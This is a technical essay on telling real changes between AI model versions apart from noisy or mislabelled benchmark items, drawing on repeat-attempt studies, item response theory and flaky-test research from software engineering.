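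Researchers with only one attempt per version therefore have to assume something about how models answer. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after a stage of training to see what they had forgotten. They subtracted the flips that lucky guesses would cause, assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. If accuracy is *a* before training and *b* after it, their estimate is

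chance flips from right to wrong = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor is the share of questions that the old model got right by luck. With four options per question and 60% accuracy for both versions, the estimate is 5.3% of questions.

That may well be too low. To score 60%, the model must know 47% of the answers and guess the other 53%. If training changed nothing, each guessed question goes from right to wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so 10% of all questions flip this way by chance. The formula gives about half that because it assumes the new model does as well on the questions the old model guessed as on all the others. Even a perfect correction would give only a total, without identifying which flips came from lucky guesses.

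### How many items an update changes

A direct way to separate noise from change is to run each version many times. Xu and Wu (2026) did this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, running three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 50 times each on 900 items. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

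Xu and Wu count an item as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change is statistically significant after correcting for the large number of items.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
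| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, results changed reliably on between 12% and 24% of items, some for the better and some for the worse. A small difference in accuracy can hide many of these changes. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, but these changes affected almost a fifth of the prompts.

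Xu and Wu used a permutation null to check whether noise could produce these counts. They pooled the 100 results for each item, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole classification. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, no item counted as changed. However, this check doesn't rule out drift in OpenAI's service. The researchers tested the three models one after another over two weeks, so a change in the service between those phases would look like a difference between versions.

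They then imitated an ordinary benchmark history by drawing one of the 50 results at random for each item and model. The table adds up all three comparisons:

| Verdict from 50 attempts per version | Flipped | Did not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably changed | 225 | 232 | 457 |
| Practically equivalent | 51 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Inconclusive | 120 | 255 | 375 |
| Total | 396 | 2,304 | 2,700 |

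An item is practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. The inconclusive items meet neither standard.

57% of the flips were on items that had reliably changed, 13% on items that had hardly changed, and the other 30% on items that could be either. Single draws also missed about half of the reliable changes. Of the 225 flips on reliably changed items, 18 went the wrong way, such as from pass to fail on an item that had improved.

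The three comparisons overlap, so these counts provide less evidence than they seem to. When three models each pass or fail an item, either no pair of models disagrees or exactly two pairs do. The 396 flips therefore come from only 198 of the 900 items.

Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models' results could readily change. They tried 30 items from each of several candidate benchmarks and looked for items that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. Omni-MATH had 21 such items, while MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, had only two. Both reliable changes and flips should be much rarer on a benchmark that current models have nearly solved.

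### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found similar rates in much smaller models. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered each question ten times. Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error:

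index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / S

*S* is the typical error in the difference between two pass rates. Cacioli estimated it by splitting each question's ten attempts into halves and checking how well the halves agreed across the benchmark. The change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

On this measure, 21.3% of questions changed for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen. In both families, nearly as many questions got worse as got better, and accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Cacioli also reports results after removing the questions that both versions always passed or always failed. For Llama, he reports 591 changed questions in this smaller set but only 426 on the full benchmark, so the full-benchmark figures are safer to use.

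Even those may be too high. Cacioli used one value of *S* for every question in a pair, and it is small because most questions hardly vary, so a difference of two passes out of ten is enough to count as reliable. If both versions have *p* = 0.5 on a question, they will differ by at least that much half the time. Larger shifts are better evidence. Among the changed questions, 71% for Llama and 84% for Qwen moved by at least four passes out of ten, which is about 15% and 24% of the benchmark.

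Cacioli also reports a permutation null, but it seems to test only the direction of the changes. Its 95th percentiles, 229 questions for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are almost exactly what we would expect if a coin toss decided the direction of each of Llama's 426 changes and Qwen's 560. Shuffling would produce this result if it kept a version's ten attempts at a question together and swapped only the version labels. Xu and Wu shuffled individual attempts, which tests whether noise could create the changes.

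For Llama, Cacioli also compared one run of each version at temperature zero, where a tiny change in the model can still flip a result if two answers have almost equal probability. Of 1,997 questions, 329 flipped, and 83 of those flips (25%) were on questions without a reliable change. Those 83 were 5% of the roughly 1,572 questions without a reliable change. Cacioli's abstract incorrectly says that the single runs falsely flagged 25% of *unchanged* questions, and Xu and Wu repeat this. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%).

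### Genuine flips are common

Reliably changed items accounted for 57% of flips in Xu and Wu's study and 75% in Cacioli's. At Google, only 9.8% of flips were genuine.

Noise also causes some of the flips on items that have changed, so the comparison is not exact. In Xu and Wu's data, 207 flips on reliably changed items went in the direction of the change and 18 went against it. Dividing the difference by 457 gives an average change in pass probability of about 0.41, so the average squared change is at least 0.17. These items flipped 49% of the time, so noise could account for up to two-thirds of their flips. Even then, squared change on these items would account for at least a fifth of all 396 flips, about twice Google's share.

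Wang's measurements show that noise can dominate much more than that. Wang splits the disagreement between two models, averaged over a benchmark, into noise and real differences. On MATH500, the standard error due to real differences was typically less than half the standard error due to noise. The squares of these errors add, so real differences typically explain less than a fifth of the disagreement between two models with similar accuracy. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. The ratio there was about one to six, so real differences explain less than 3% of the disagreement. Wang argues that with this much noise, nobody can reliably attribute the disagreement to the questions.

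The balance between noise and genuine change depends heavily on the models and the benchmark, but neither noise nor genuine change shows that an item is faulty. At Google, most of the flips left after engineers set the genuine ones aside come from flakiness, which is what they are looking for. Doing the same with a benchmark history leaves a mixture of borderline and unreliable items.

Genuine changes are also far more frequent between versions of a model than between versions of software. In *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) counted 7.7 million breaking tests in three months of more recent Google data, or about one in 16,000 of the 120 billion combinations of a test and a testing cycle. In Xu and Wu's data, about one item in six changed reliably in the average comparison.

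Faulty items can be hard to find among so many changes. Between successive versions, 14.5% of Xu and Wu's single-draw results flipped, so an average item would flip 1.3 times over nine updates. The erratic grader that rejects 10% of correct answers would cause 1.6 flips on an item that every version solves. Most items never flip, so that faulty item would flip more than most, but it would rank below any sound item that the models kept switching between solving and failing.

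### Changes that do not last

Suppose ten versions attempt a sound item once each. If the first five always fail and the last five always pass, the history has one flip in nine consecutive pairs, a flip rate of 0.11. If instead the ability comes and goes between versions, the history might be FPPFPFFPPF, which has six flips in nine pairs, a rate of 0.67. The item is still sound and the results still contain no noise, but it now ranks above a question with two equally defensible answers, which has an expected flip rate of 0.5.

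In Xu and Wu's data, the next version undid many of the changes, whereas breakages in software normally persist. In their single draws, 126 items flipped from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 135 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and 135 from GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. An item that flips at both updates ends where it started, so it doesn't flip in the direct comparison. There are (126 + 135 − 135)/2 = 63 such items, so the second update reversed half the flips from the first.

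Noise explains some of these reversals, but the reliable changes follow a similar pattern. There were 148 at the first update, 144 at the second and 165 when the first model was compared directly with the last. The same calculation suggests that roughly 60 items changed and then changed back. The estimate is imprecise because an item can fall just short of the 20-point threshold in one comparison and pass it in another. On Omni-MATH, 23% of problems changed at the first update and 24% at the second, but only 15% differed between the first model and the last. The average pass rate on the five problems rated hardest rose from 37% to 60%, then fell to 39%.

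A model's score can change between versions even when its ability doesn't. When Sol replaced GPT-5.5, accuracy on IFBench fell by 3.9 points under the strict grader, but by only 0.04 points under a looser grader that ignores some surface formatting. Almost all of the decline came from how Sol formatted its responses. Grading format strictly is reasonable on a benchmark of exact instructions, but it would be a fault on a mathematics benchmark. There, a new version's formatting can consistently flip the result on an item that is an unreliable measure of mathematical ability.

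Answers also switch between right and wrong within a single training run. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and saved eight intermediate copies, or checkpoints, of each. They tested each checkpoint once per question at temperature zero. Up to 32.3% of questions on OlympiadBench and 52.5% on AMC, both sets of competition problems, went from right to wrong at least once between consecutive checkpoints.

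Chance could produce many of these changes. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at every checkpoint, it would go from right to wrong at least once across eight checkpoints 96% of the time. The results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, look a lot like guessing. The final models scored between 13% and 34%, but for 65% to 81% of the questions, at least one checkpoint had given the correct answer. Eight independent guesses would include a correct one 90% of the time.

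Another experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence that ability comes and goes. They spread 64 attempts at each problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over the eight checkpoints. This solved over 19 percentage points more of the problems than 64 attempts by the final checkpoint alone. If every checkpoint had the same pass probability on each problem, spreading the attempts would make no difference. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

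Older work on image classifiers suggests that some of this movement comes from retraining alone. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips, which are images that an old classifier labels correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images.

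Yan and colleagues also trained a smaller network twice, and 6.4% of images were negative flips. When they averaged the outputs within each of two groups of such networks and compared the groups, this fell to 1.7%. Averaging also lowered the error rate, but much less, from about 30% to 26%. Most of the negative flips therefore seem to have come from random differences between training runs. If the same is true of language models, each newly trained version has some gains and losses that are due to chance, and there is no reason to expect them to persist in later versions.

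### No item is out of reach of an update

Engineers at Google can often rule out a code change as the cause of a failure because they know which files each test depends on. Breakages there also tend to be local. Kondareddy and colleagues found that almost half of the code changes that broke anything broke a single test target, and only about a quarter broke ten or more.

Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, because all its answers depend on the same billions of numbers, called weights. Training on one subject adjusts weights that the model also uses for others, so an evaluator can't be sure that an update didn't affect a given item.

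Training a model on code can flip its result on a history question, unlike a README edit, which can't break a program. Harmon and colleagues examined general models that developers had trained further on code or mathematics. These models forgot a low to moderate amount across many kinds of knowledge. In one kind of test, a model specialised in code could answer a question about US presidents and then add code, which made the answer hard to extract for grading.

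Earlier updates don't show where the next one will be better or worse either. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 was worse than its predecessor at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 was worse at law and better at the other three. Among 431 questions that could be compared across the two families, the changes correlated at only 0.11. A change in one family therefore hardly helps predict the change in the other, though a question could still be unstable in both and move in opposite directions.

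An evaluator with access to the weights can try to measure how much an update changed the model on each item. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests how well several such measures predict negative flips, the correct answers that become wrong, across five updates of small open models and six benchmarks. It scores each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen item that didn't flip, so guessing scores 0.5.

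In Sheng and Lu's tests on MMLU-Pro, the best predictor was the new model's confidence in its answer. Low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on questions that the old model had answered correctly, and 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. For code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same response often added information, but no measure was best for every task or update.

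The new model's low confidence on an item is a poor substitute for a list of changed files. Low confidence is typical of borderline items and doesn't show whether the update affected the item. The measures that do compare the two versions need internal data that providers of commercial models don't release.

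## Telling a changed model from an unreliable item

Since nobody can list the items that an update affects, an evaluator who sees a flip between two versions has to measure whether the model changed. The most direct way is to have each version attempt the item several times. The average within-version disagreement is then p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), which is exactly the noise in the chance of a flip between the two versions. Subtracting it leaves the real change:

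cross-version disagreement − average within-version disagreement = (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose the older version passes three of ten attempts and the newer one passes eight. Of the 100 ways to pair an old attempt with a new one, six have only the old attempt passing (3 × 2) and 56 have only the new one passing (7 × 8), so the cross-version disagreement is 0.62. The disagreement between attempts by the same version is 0.47 for the older version and 0.36 for the newer one, an average of 0.41. Subtracting this average from 0.62 gives an estimated squared change of 0.21, and its square root is a shift of about 0.46 in pass probability. This is slightly less than the observed gap of 0.5 because chance tends to widen gaps and the subtraction corrects for it.

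| Passes out of 10, older version | Passes out of 10, newer version | Cross-version disagreement | Average within-version disagreement | Estimated squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A squared change can't be negative, but its estimate must sometimes fall below zero to average zero on unchanged items. An evaluator who wants the average change over a benchmark should keep these negative estimates. Two attempts per version are enough in principle for that average, because the errors largely cancel over hundreds of items.

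Judging a single item takes many more attempts. If both versions pass with probability 0.5, their pass counts out of ten differ by three or more 26% of the time, and by five or more 4% of the time. With three attempts each, even a change from no passes to three is weak evidence, because when three of the six attempts pass, all three fall in the same version by chance one time in ten. Cacioli calculates a reliability of 0.80 with two attempts per question and 0.90 with three. Those coefficients are high mainly because most questions in the study always passed or always failed, so they are little help in judging an item near *p* = 0.5.

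The subtraction also assumes that only the version differs between the two sets of attempts. Alternating between the versions helps, since a change in the service or the environment then affects both. Alternating is possible only while both versions are available, and providers retire old models on published schedules, as Xu and Wu point out. An evaluator who wants to compare them later has to collect repeat attempts from the old model before it is retired.

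Even a perfect estimate of the pass probability shows only whether it changed between versions, not whether the item is reliable. If the probability did not change and runs of the same version often disagree, the item may be borderline or unreliable. The evaluator still has to rescore saved responses or read the item to find out which.

### A flakiness score built on retries

Software engineers have a similar problem when a test fails, because the cause may be the code or the test. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* describes a score that the company, now called Meta, introduced in 2018 to separate the two. It gives each test two numbers:

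- **pb** is the chance of a bad state, in which the code or the outside services make the test fail every time.
- **pf** is the chance that the test fails in a good state, in which it could have passed. This is the flakiness score.

Facebook retries failures but not passes, so with one retry there are three possible outcomes. The test passes on the first attempt if the state is good and no flaky failure occurs. It fails and then passes if the state is good and only the first attempt is a flaky failure. It fails twice if the state is bad, or if the state is good and both attempts are flaky failures.

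| Outcome | Probability | With pb = pf = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | (1 − pb)(1 − pf) | 0.81 |
| Fail, then pass | (1 − pb) × pf × (1 − pf) | 0.081 |
| Fail, then fail | pb + (1 − pb) × pf² | 0.109 |

Dividing the second probability by the first gives pf. In the example, 0.081/0.81 is 0.1, and about 92% of the double failures come from a bad state. Facebook's software estimates both numbers more carefully, using Bayesian inference on a test's recent results to get a range of plausible values for each.

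Suppose a configuration change breaks a deterministic test for a week. The test fails many times, but every retry fails too, so it never fails and then passes. The model attributes the failures to pb, and the flakiness score stays close to zero, whereas a plain failure rate would make the test look very unreliable.

The calculation depends on the state staying the same between the attempt and the retry. Facebook deliberately keeps retries on the same versions of the configuration and outside services. Facebook needs no extra test runs because retries are already part of its normal work. A benchmark history with one attempt per version has no retries, so it gives only the overall chance of a pass. A chance of 0.81 is equally consistent with pb = 0.19 and no flakiness, or with pf = 0.19 and no bad states.

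Adding retries to a benchmark would solve that problem but not the deeper one, which is that "good state" has no clear meaning for a borderline item. In software, a failure in a good state is always a fault, but a model may solve a sound problem on only half its attempts. The three outcomes then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the formulas give pb = 0 and pf = 0.5, so the sound item is scored as very flaky. An item with a wrong answer key, by contrast, does not look flaky, because a strong model fails it on every attempt, which looks like a permanent bad state.

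Facebook acknowledges that a test can contain a wrong assertion, but expects engineers to notice and fix it quickly. That is reasonable when everyone expects tests to pass. On a hard benchmark, evaluators expect failures, so they are much less likely to notice a wrong answer key. Passes are also less trustworthy than in software, because a model guessing at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

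Facebook's use of a baseline does carry over well. Its engineers compare each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework, because repairs can't make a test more reliable than that. The minimum flakiness is well below 1% for unit tests but reaches 10% in some frameworks that test a whole application. An evaluator could add a trivial task to an agent benchmark, such as creating an empty file. Any competent model should pass it every time, so its failures would measure how much noise the harness and environment add to the other tasks.

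### Letting ability change over time

Repeat attempts cost money, and old versions may no longer be available. Item response theory offers a way to use the single results that already exist, because it pools information over all the items. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes how researchers extend the usual model to people who learn between tests. They give ability a time index:

chance of passing at time t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_t − b)))

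The difficulty *b* stays fixed while the ability θ_t changes, and another equation limits how θ_t can change. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) models ability as changing continuously and allows for tests at irregular intervals, which also suits AI models released at irregular intervals.

An item can then stand out because its history doesn't fit the versions' abilities. Suppose six successive versions have abilities of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and an item has a difficulty of 0.

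| History, oldest version first | Flips | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| FFFPPP | 1 | 22% |
| PFPFPF | 5 | 0.05% |
| PPPFFF | 1 | 0.003% |

FFFPPP and PPPFFF have the same flip rate, but we would expect FFFPPP as models improve, and PPPFFF is about 8,000 times less likely. PPPFFF fits that expectation even worse than PFPFPF, which flips at every opportunity. A wrong answer key could easily produce PPPFFF if weak models make the same mistake as the key and strong models don't.

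Real versions are much closer in ability than this. The 22 models in the leaderboard by Patel and colleagues span only a little more than three units on a similar scale. If ability rose by 0.2 with each version, FFFPPP would be only six times as likely as PPPFFF, and a sound item could easily produce either.

Land and Bikel turn this kind of misfit into a detector. They start from the two-parameter curve, which has a discrimination, *a*, as well as a difficulty, *b*, and add two more parameters, *c* and *d*:

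p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *c* is the pass probability of a very weak model, and *d* is that of an arbitrarily strong one. They fit two curves to each item, one with *d* = 1 and one with *d* = 0, and compare how well each matches the results. A hard but sound item fits better with *d* = 1, because the strongest models pass it. If *d* = 0 fits better, passing becomes less likely as ability rises. Of the 874 items with this pattern, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

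Land and Bikel had data from 114 models, far more than most benchmark histories include. With 57 models, 97% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The figure fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Those smaller groups still covered the full range of ability from 2023 to 2026, which a dozen versions from one developer might not. Land and Bikel warn that their precision may not hold when one model family dominates the data.

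A statistical model that gives each version a single ability also has trouble with sound items on which a new version does worse. Xu and Wu describe an anonymous 2026 study, *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models*, that estimates how ability changes across 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with one attempt per item. When the estimated ability rises, the statistical model raises the pass probability of every item, so it can't represent an update that helps on some items and hurts on others. According to Xu and Wu, the study notes that finding such mixed changes would require looking at the flips, which one attempt per version doesn't support.

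Xu and Wu found that accuracy rose on all three of their benchmarks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 did worse on 56 of the 148 items that reliably changed. A single rising ability can't explain those 56, so they would tend to look like misfits even if nothing was wrong with them. Giving each version a separate ability for each subject would help if the losses were concentrated in particular subjects, but it wouldn't help with gains and losses among similar questions.

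Any such model is also limited in what it can learn from passes and fails, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If outside websites disappear and every task in an agent benchmark becomes a little harder, the pass/fail history looks the same as if the newer AI models were a little weaker. A single task that breaks while the others keep working should still stand out.

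The approach is more promising for faults in the grader. Patel and colleagues had five models grade the responses and gave each grader its own leniency term. The graders' raw scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but after this correction, using any one grader alone put a model within three ranks of where it stood when all five were used. An evaluator who replaces the grader partway through a history could use the same method if both graders score some of the same responses. The method corrects for a grader's general strictness but not for its errors on a particular item.

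### Comparing unrelated model families

If an item flips when one developer releases a new version, the update is an obvious possible explanation. That explanation is weaker if the item also flips between versions from other developers. In Cacioli's data, reliable changes in Llama were almost unrelated to those in Qwen, so flips that recur across families are more likely to come from something the families share, such as the question, the grader or the environment.

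Suppose one item in seven flips at each update, roughly the rate in Xu and Wu's single draws, and an evaluator looks at one update from each of four model families. If every item were equally likely to flip, about one in 2,400 would flip in all four. But an item that every version passes half the time has a one in 16 chance of doing so, and sound borderline items can also have that pass rate. Flips in all four families therefore make a change in one model a less likely explanation, but they don't distinguish unreliable items from borderline ones.

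The flips would also be common even if no item were faulty. *The Moving Target* covers three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with 36,000 results on trustworthiness benchmarks. The average change between consecutive generations was well above the paper's no-change reference. With changes in every family, some items will flip in several families by coincidence.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, since they learn from much of the same text. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find faulty items, after seeing precision rise with both the number and the variety of models. Mistakes that models share can still make a sound question look faulty. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions that they had assumed to be sound. On these six, weak models answered almost at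 random while strong ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel note that this pattern can't be distinguished from a wrong answer key using the results alone.

Comparing families can also reveal when a model has learned the wrong answers. On preference benchmarks, one reward model (a model trained to score responses) agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. In a run history, a version like that could start passing a mislabelled item after a long series of failures, and the flip would look like progress.

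The best way to find faults in the environment may be to test a model that doesn't change. An evaluator can keep the weights and serving software of an open model fixed and rerun it every month. If the model starts to fail every time on a task it used to pass reliably, the cause can't be a new version of the model.

### Forgetting during training

Flip counts have already identified wrong labels in a study where the model was constantly changing. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) followed image classifiers through training. A classifier is trained on each image many times, and its weights change after every small batch. The researchers recorded a "forgetting event" whenever the classifier got an image right one time and wrong the next, which is a flip from pass to fail.

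They then gave random labels to 20% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The most forgotten images were relabeled ones, and the classifier either forgot each relabeled image at least once or never learned it. It forgot the same images far less often when they kept their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the increase.

The counts were also stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two training runs with different random seeds. To see how much forgetting could happen by chance, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the classifier's updates so that they no longer moved it in a useful direction. Images then had at most two forgetting events, and usually none or one.

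This is the best evidence that a flip count can find bad labels while a model changes, but it depends on the classifier having been trained on those labels. Each time the classifier saw a mislabelled cat, the update pushed it towards the wrong answer, and the correctly labelled cats then pushed it back, which would produce repeated flips. Developers shouldn't train on benchmark items, so a wrong answer key shouldn't affect the model this way. A good model gives the right answer and is marked wrong every time.

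Toneva and colleagues also ranked images that the classifier never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. An ordinary flip rate gives an item with no passes a score of zero. Applied to a benchmark, their rule would move items with wrong answer keys to the top, along with every sound item that is still too hard for the models.

Even in training, a high forgetting count doesn't always indicate a wrong label, since many of the most often forgotten images had correct labels but unusual content. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, argue that flip counts and similar measures can't properly separate mislabelled examples from rare or complex ones. They instead train a classifier on half the data until it gets every example right, then continue training on the other half only, and record when it starts getting each example from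 the first half permanently wrong.

The classifier lost mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. It kept most of the complex examples, presumably because similar examples in the second half reinforced them. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this measure ranked a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for measures from ordinary training. In a set of film reviews, the examples lost earliest included "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

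The method of Maini and colleagues can't be used on most benchmarks because it would require training on the test items, but it is a useful precedent. Mislabelled and difficult examples looked similar in the record of normal training, and a further experiment that affected them differently separated them much better.

### Using flips to choose which items to repeat

Evaluators can apply the same idea by using flips as a quick first screen and running repeat attempts only on the items that flip. *Empirically evaluating flaky test detection techniques* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2023) presents and tests a similar method for software, CANNIER, which combines a fast classifier with reruns. The classifier uses features such as a test's running time and how much code it covers to estimate the chance that the test is flaky. CANNIER accepts the classifier's verdict if this chance is very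 high or very low, and reruns only the tests in between.

One of their examples is Airflow, an open-source program with 3,251 tests, of which 66 had proved flaky in 2,500 runs.

| Method | Computing time | Cost | Flaky tests found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 reruns of every test | 19.6 hours | $38.77 | 66 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 0.01 hours | $0.02 | 40 | 26 |
| CANNIER | 8.9 hours | $17.68 | 63 | 0 |

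The saving on Airflow was 54%. Over 30 projects and three different rerun methods, Parry and colleagues report an average saving of 88%.

Xu and Wu's data allow a rough estimate of how many attempts a benchmark evaluator could save by retesting only the items that flip. Running two model versions 50 times each on 900 items takes 90,000 attempts. Running each version once takes 1,800. An average of 132 items flipped per comparison, so making the full 100 attempts on only those items takes another 13,200. The total is 15,000, a saving of 83%. If the single attempts already exist from routine benchmarking, the saving rises to 85%.

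The second stage should use only fresh attempts. If an item passed the screen because the older version failed it and the newer version passed it, those two results already favour the newer version. If both versions pass the item half the time and the evaluator adds nine new attempts to each screening result, the newer version's pass rate will appear 0.1 higher on average.

The price of this saving is much higher than for CANNIER, which missed three of Airflow's 66 flaky tests. Single flips missed about half of the reliable changes in Xu and Wu's data. A few more attempts in the first stage help, if the evaluator selects every item whose results are not all the same:

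| Item | Selected after 1 attempt per version | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 56% | 88% | 97% |
| Pass probability stays at 0.9 | 18% | 34% | 47% |
| Pass probability stays at 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Wrong key, so the model always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two attempts per version seem like a reasonable compromise when many items have changed, because a third attempt finds few more changes of this size and sends many more steady items to the second stage.

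Mixed results across reruns also don't prove that a benchmark item is unreliable, whereas a software test that both passes and fails on the same code is flaky by definition. Fifty attempts at an item by each model version give a good estimate of that version's pass probability, and comparing the estimates identifies the items whose pass probability changed. The evaluator can then rescore saved responses for the items that remain inconsistent, starting with those on which several unrelated model families are also inconsistent.

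Items with wrong answer keys have to be found another way, because more attempts never make them flip. The evaluator can search existing results for items that the strongest models from several developers all fail. In Land and Bikel's collection of 20,986 items, every general-purpose model contradicted the key on 27, few enough for a person to read.

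## What happens when flagged items are retried or removed

When software teams believe a test is flaky, they usually retry it after a failure and accept a later pass, quarantine it (run it, but stop its failures from blocking a change), or delete it. All three discard failures, some of which can be real.

### Faults that Chromium would have missed

Haben, Habchi and colleagues measured this risk in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, using 10,000 consecutive builds of the Chromium browser from nine months of 2022. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. It treats the failures as flaky and ignores them if a rerun passes, and reports a fault if every rerun fails. The builds contained about 1.85 million failures, fewer than 1% of which were fault-triggering.

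The researchers then trained a detector on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code. They applied it to the failures in the last 2,000 builds.

| Failures in the last 2,000 builds | Detector says flaky | Detector says fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky | 215,068 | 2,435 | 217,503 |
| Fault-triggering | 1,768 | 552 | 2,320 |

Of the failures that the detector labeled flaky, 99.2% were flaky, but it also gave that label to 76.2% of the fault-triggering failures. Its precision can be high despite these errors because flaky failures outnumber fault-triggering ones by 94 to 1. Labeling every failure flaky would give a precision of 98.9% and miss every fault.

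Most of the missed faults occurred because the detector misclassified tests with no record of flakiness in the training builds. But 463 of the 1,768 came from tests that had flaked before. A better detector of flaky tests would still have missed those, because the tests really were flaky, though they had also revealed a real fault. Over the nine months, 897 of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault (38%) also flaked in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a reported fault (73%), every test that revealed one had also flaked in another build, so quarantining all tests that ever flaked would have left no test to reveal a fault in those builds.

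A simple history rule has the same weakness. Calling a test flaky if it had flaked at least once before gave 99.8% precision and caught 87.8% of the flaky failures. The rule recognises flaky tests well, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a new failure is real.

Haben and colleagues therefore want researchers to classify individual failures instead of tests. Their own detector, trained on failures, mislabelled only 20.3% of the fault-triggering ones and caught about 1,850, but it also raised roughly 18,900 false alarms. Adding each test's running time and recent flake rate cut the false alarms to about 2,800 but raised the share of mislabelled faults to 42.3%. They consider neither version good enough for Chromium. They also concede that some of the "faults" may be flaky tests that happened to fail every rerun.

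In *230,439 Test Failures Later*, Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise flaky failures by matching their error traces to earlier ones. They used 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects and inserted bugs to produce real failures of the same tests. Matching worked extremely well in some projects and not at all in others. The paper also cites a study of Firefox in which user-reported crashes rose dramatically when developers ignored the failures of flaky tests.

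### Retrying an item until it passes

A borderline benchmark item can have the same double role, since it flips often and is also informative about a model's ability. The blog post *evals are not flaky tests* (t0yv0, 2025) shows how retries can hide a drop in performance on such an item. Suppose a model passes an item with probability 0.9, and the evaluator counts a pass on any of three attempts. The item now passes 99.9% of the time. If a change to the model then lowers the probability to 0.5, the item still passes 87.5% of the time, because it fails only when all three attempts fail.

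Other ways of combining the same three attempts show the decline much better:

| Rule for three attempts | Expected result at *p* = 0.9 | Expected result at *p* = 0.5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if any attempt passes | 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.124 |
| Average the attempts | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Pass if at least two pass | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.472 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.604 |

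The strictest rule has the largest drop, but it also fails an unchanged item with *p* = 0.9 more than a quarter of the time.

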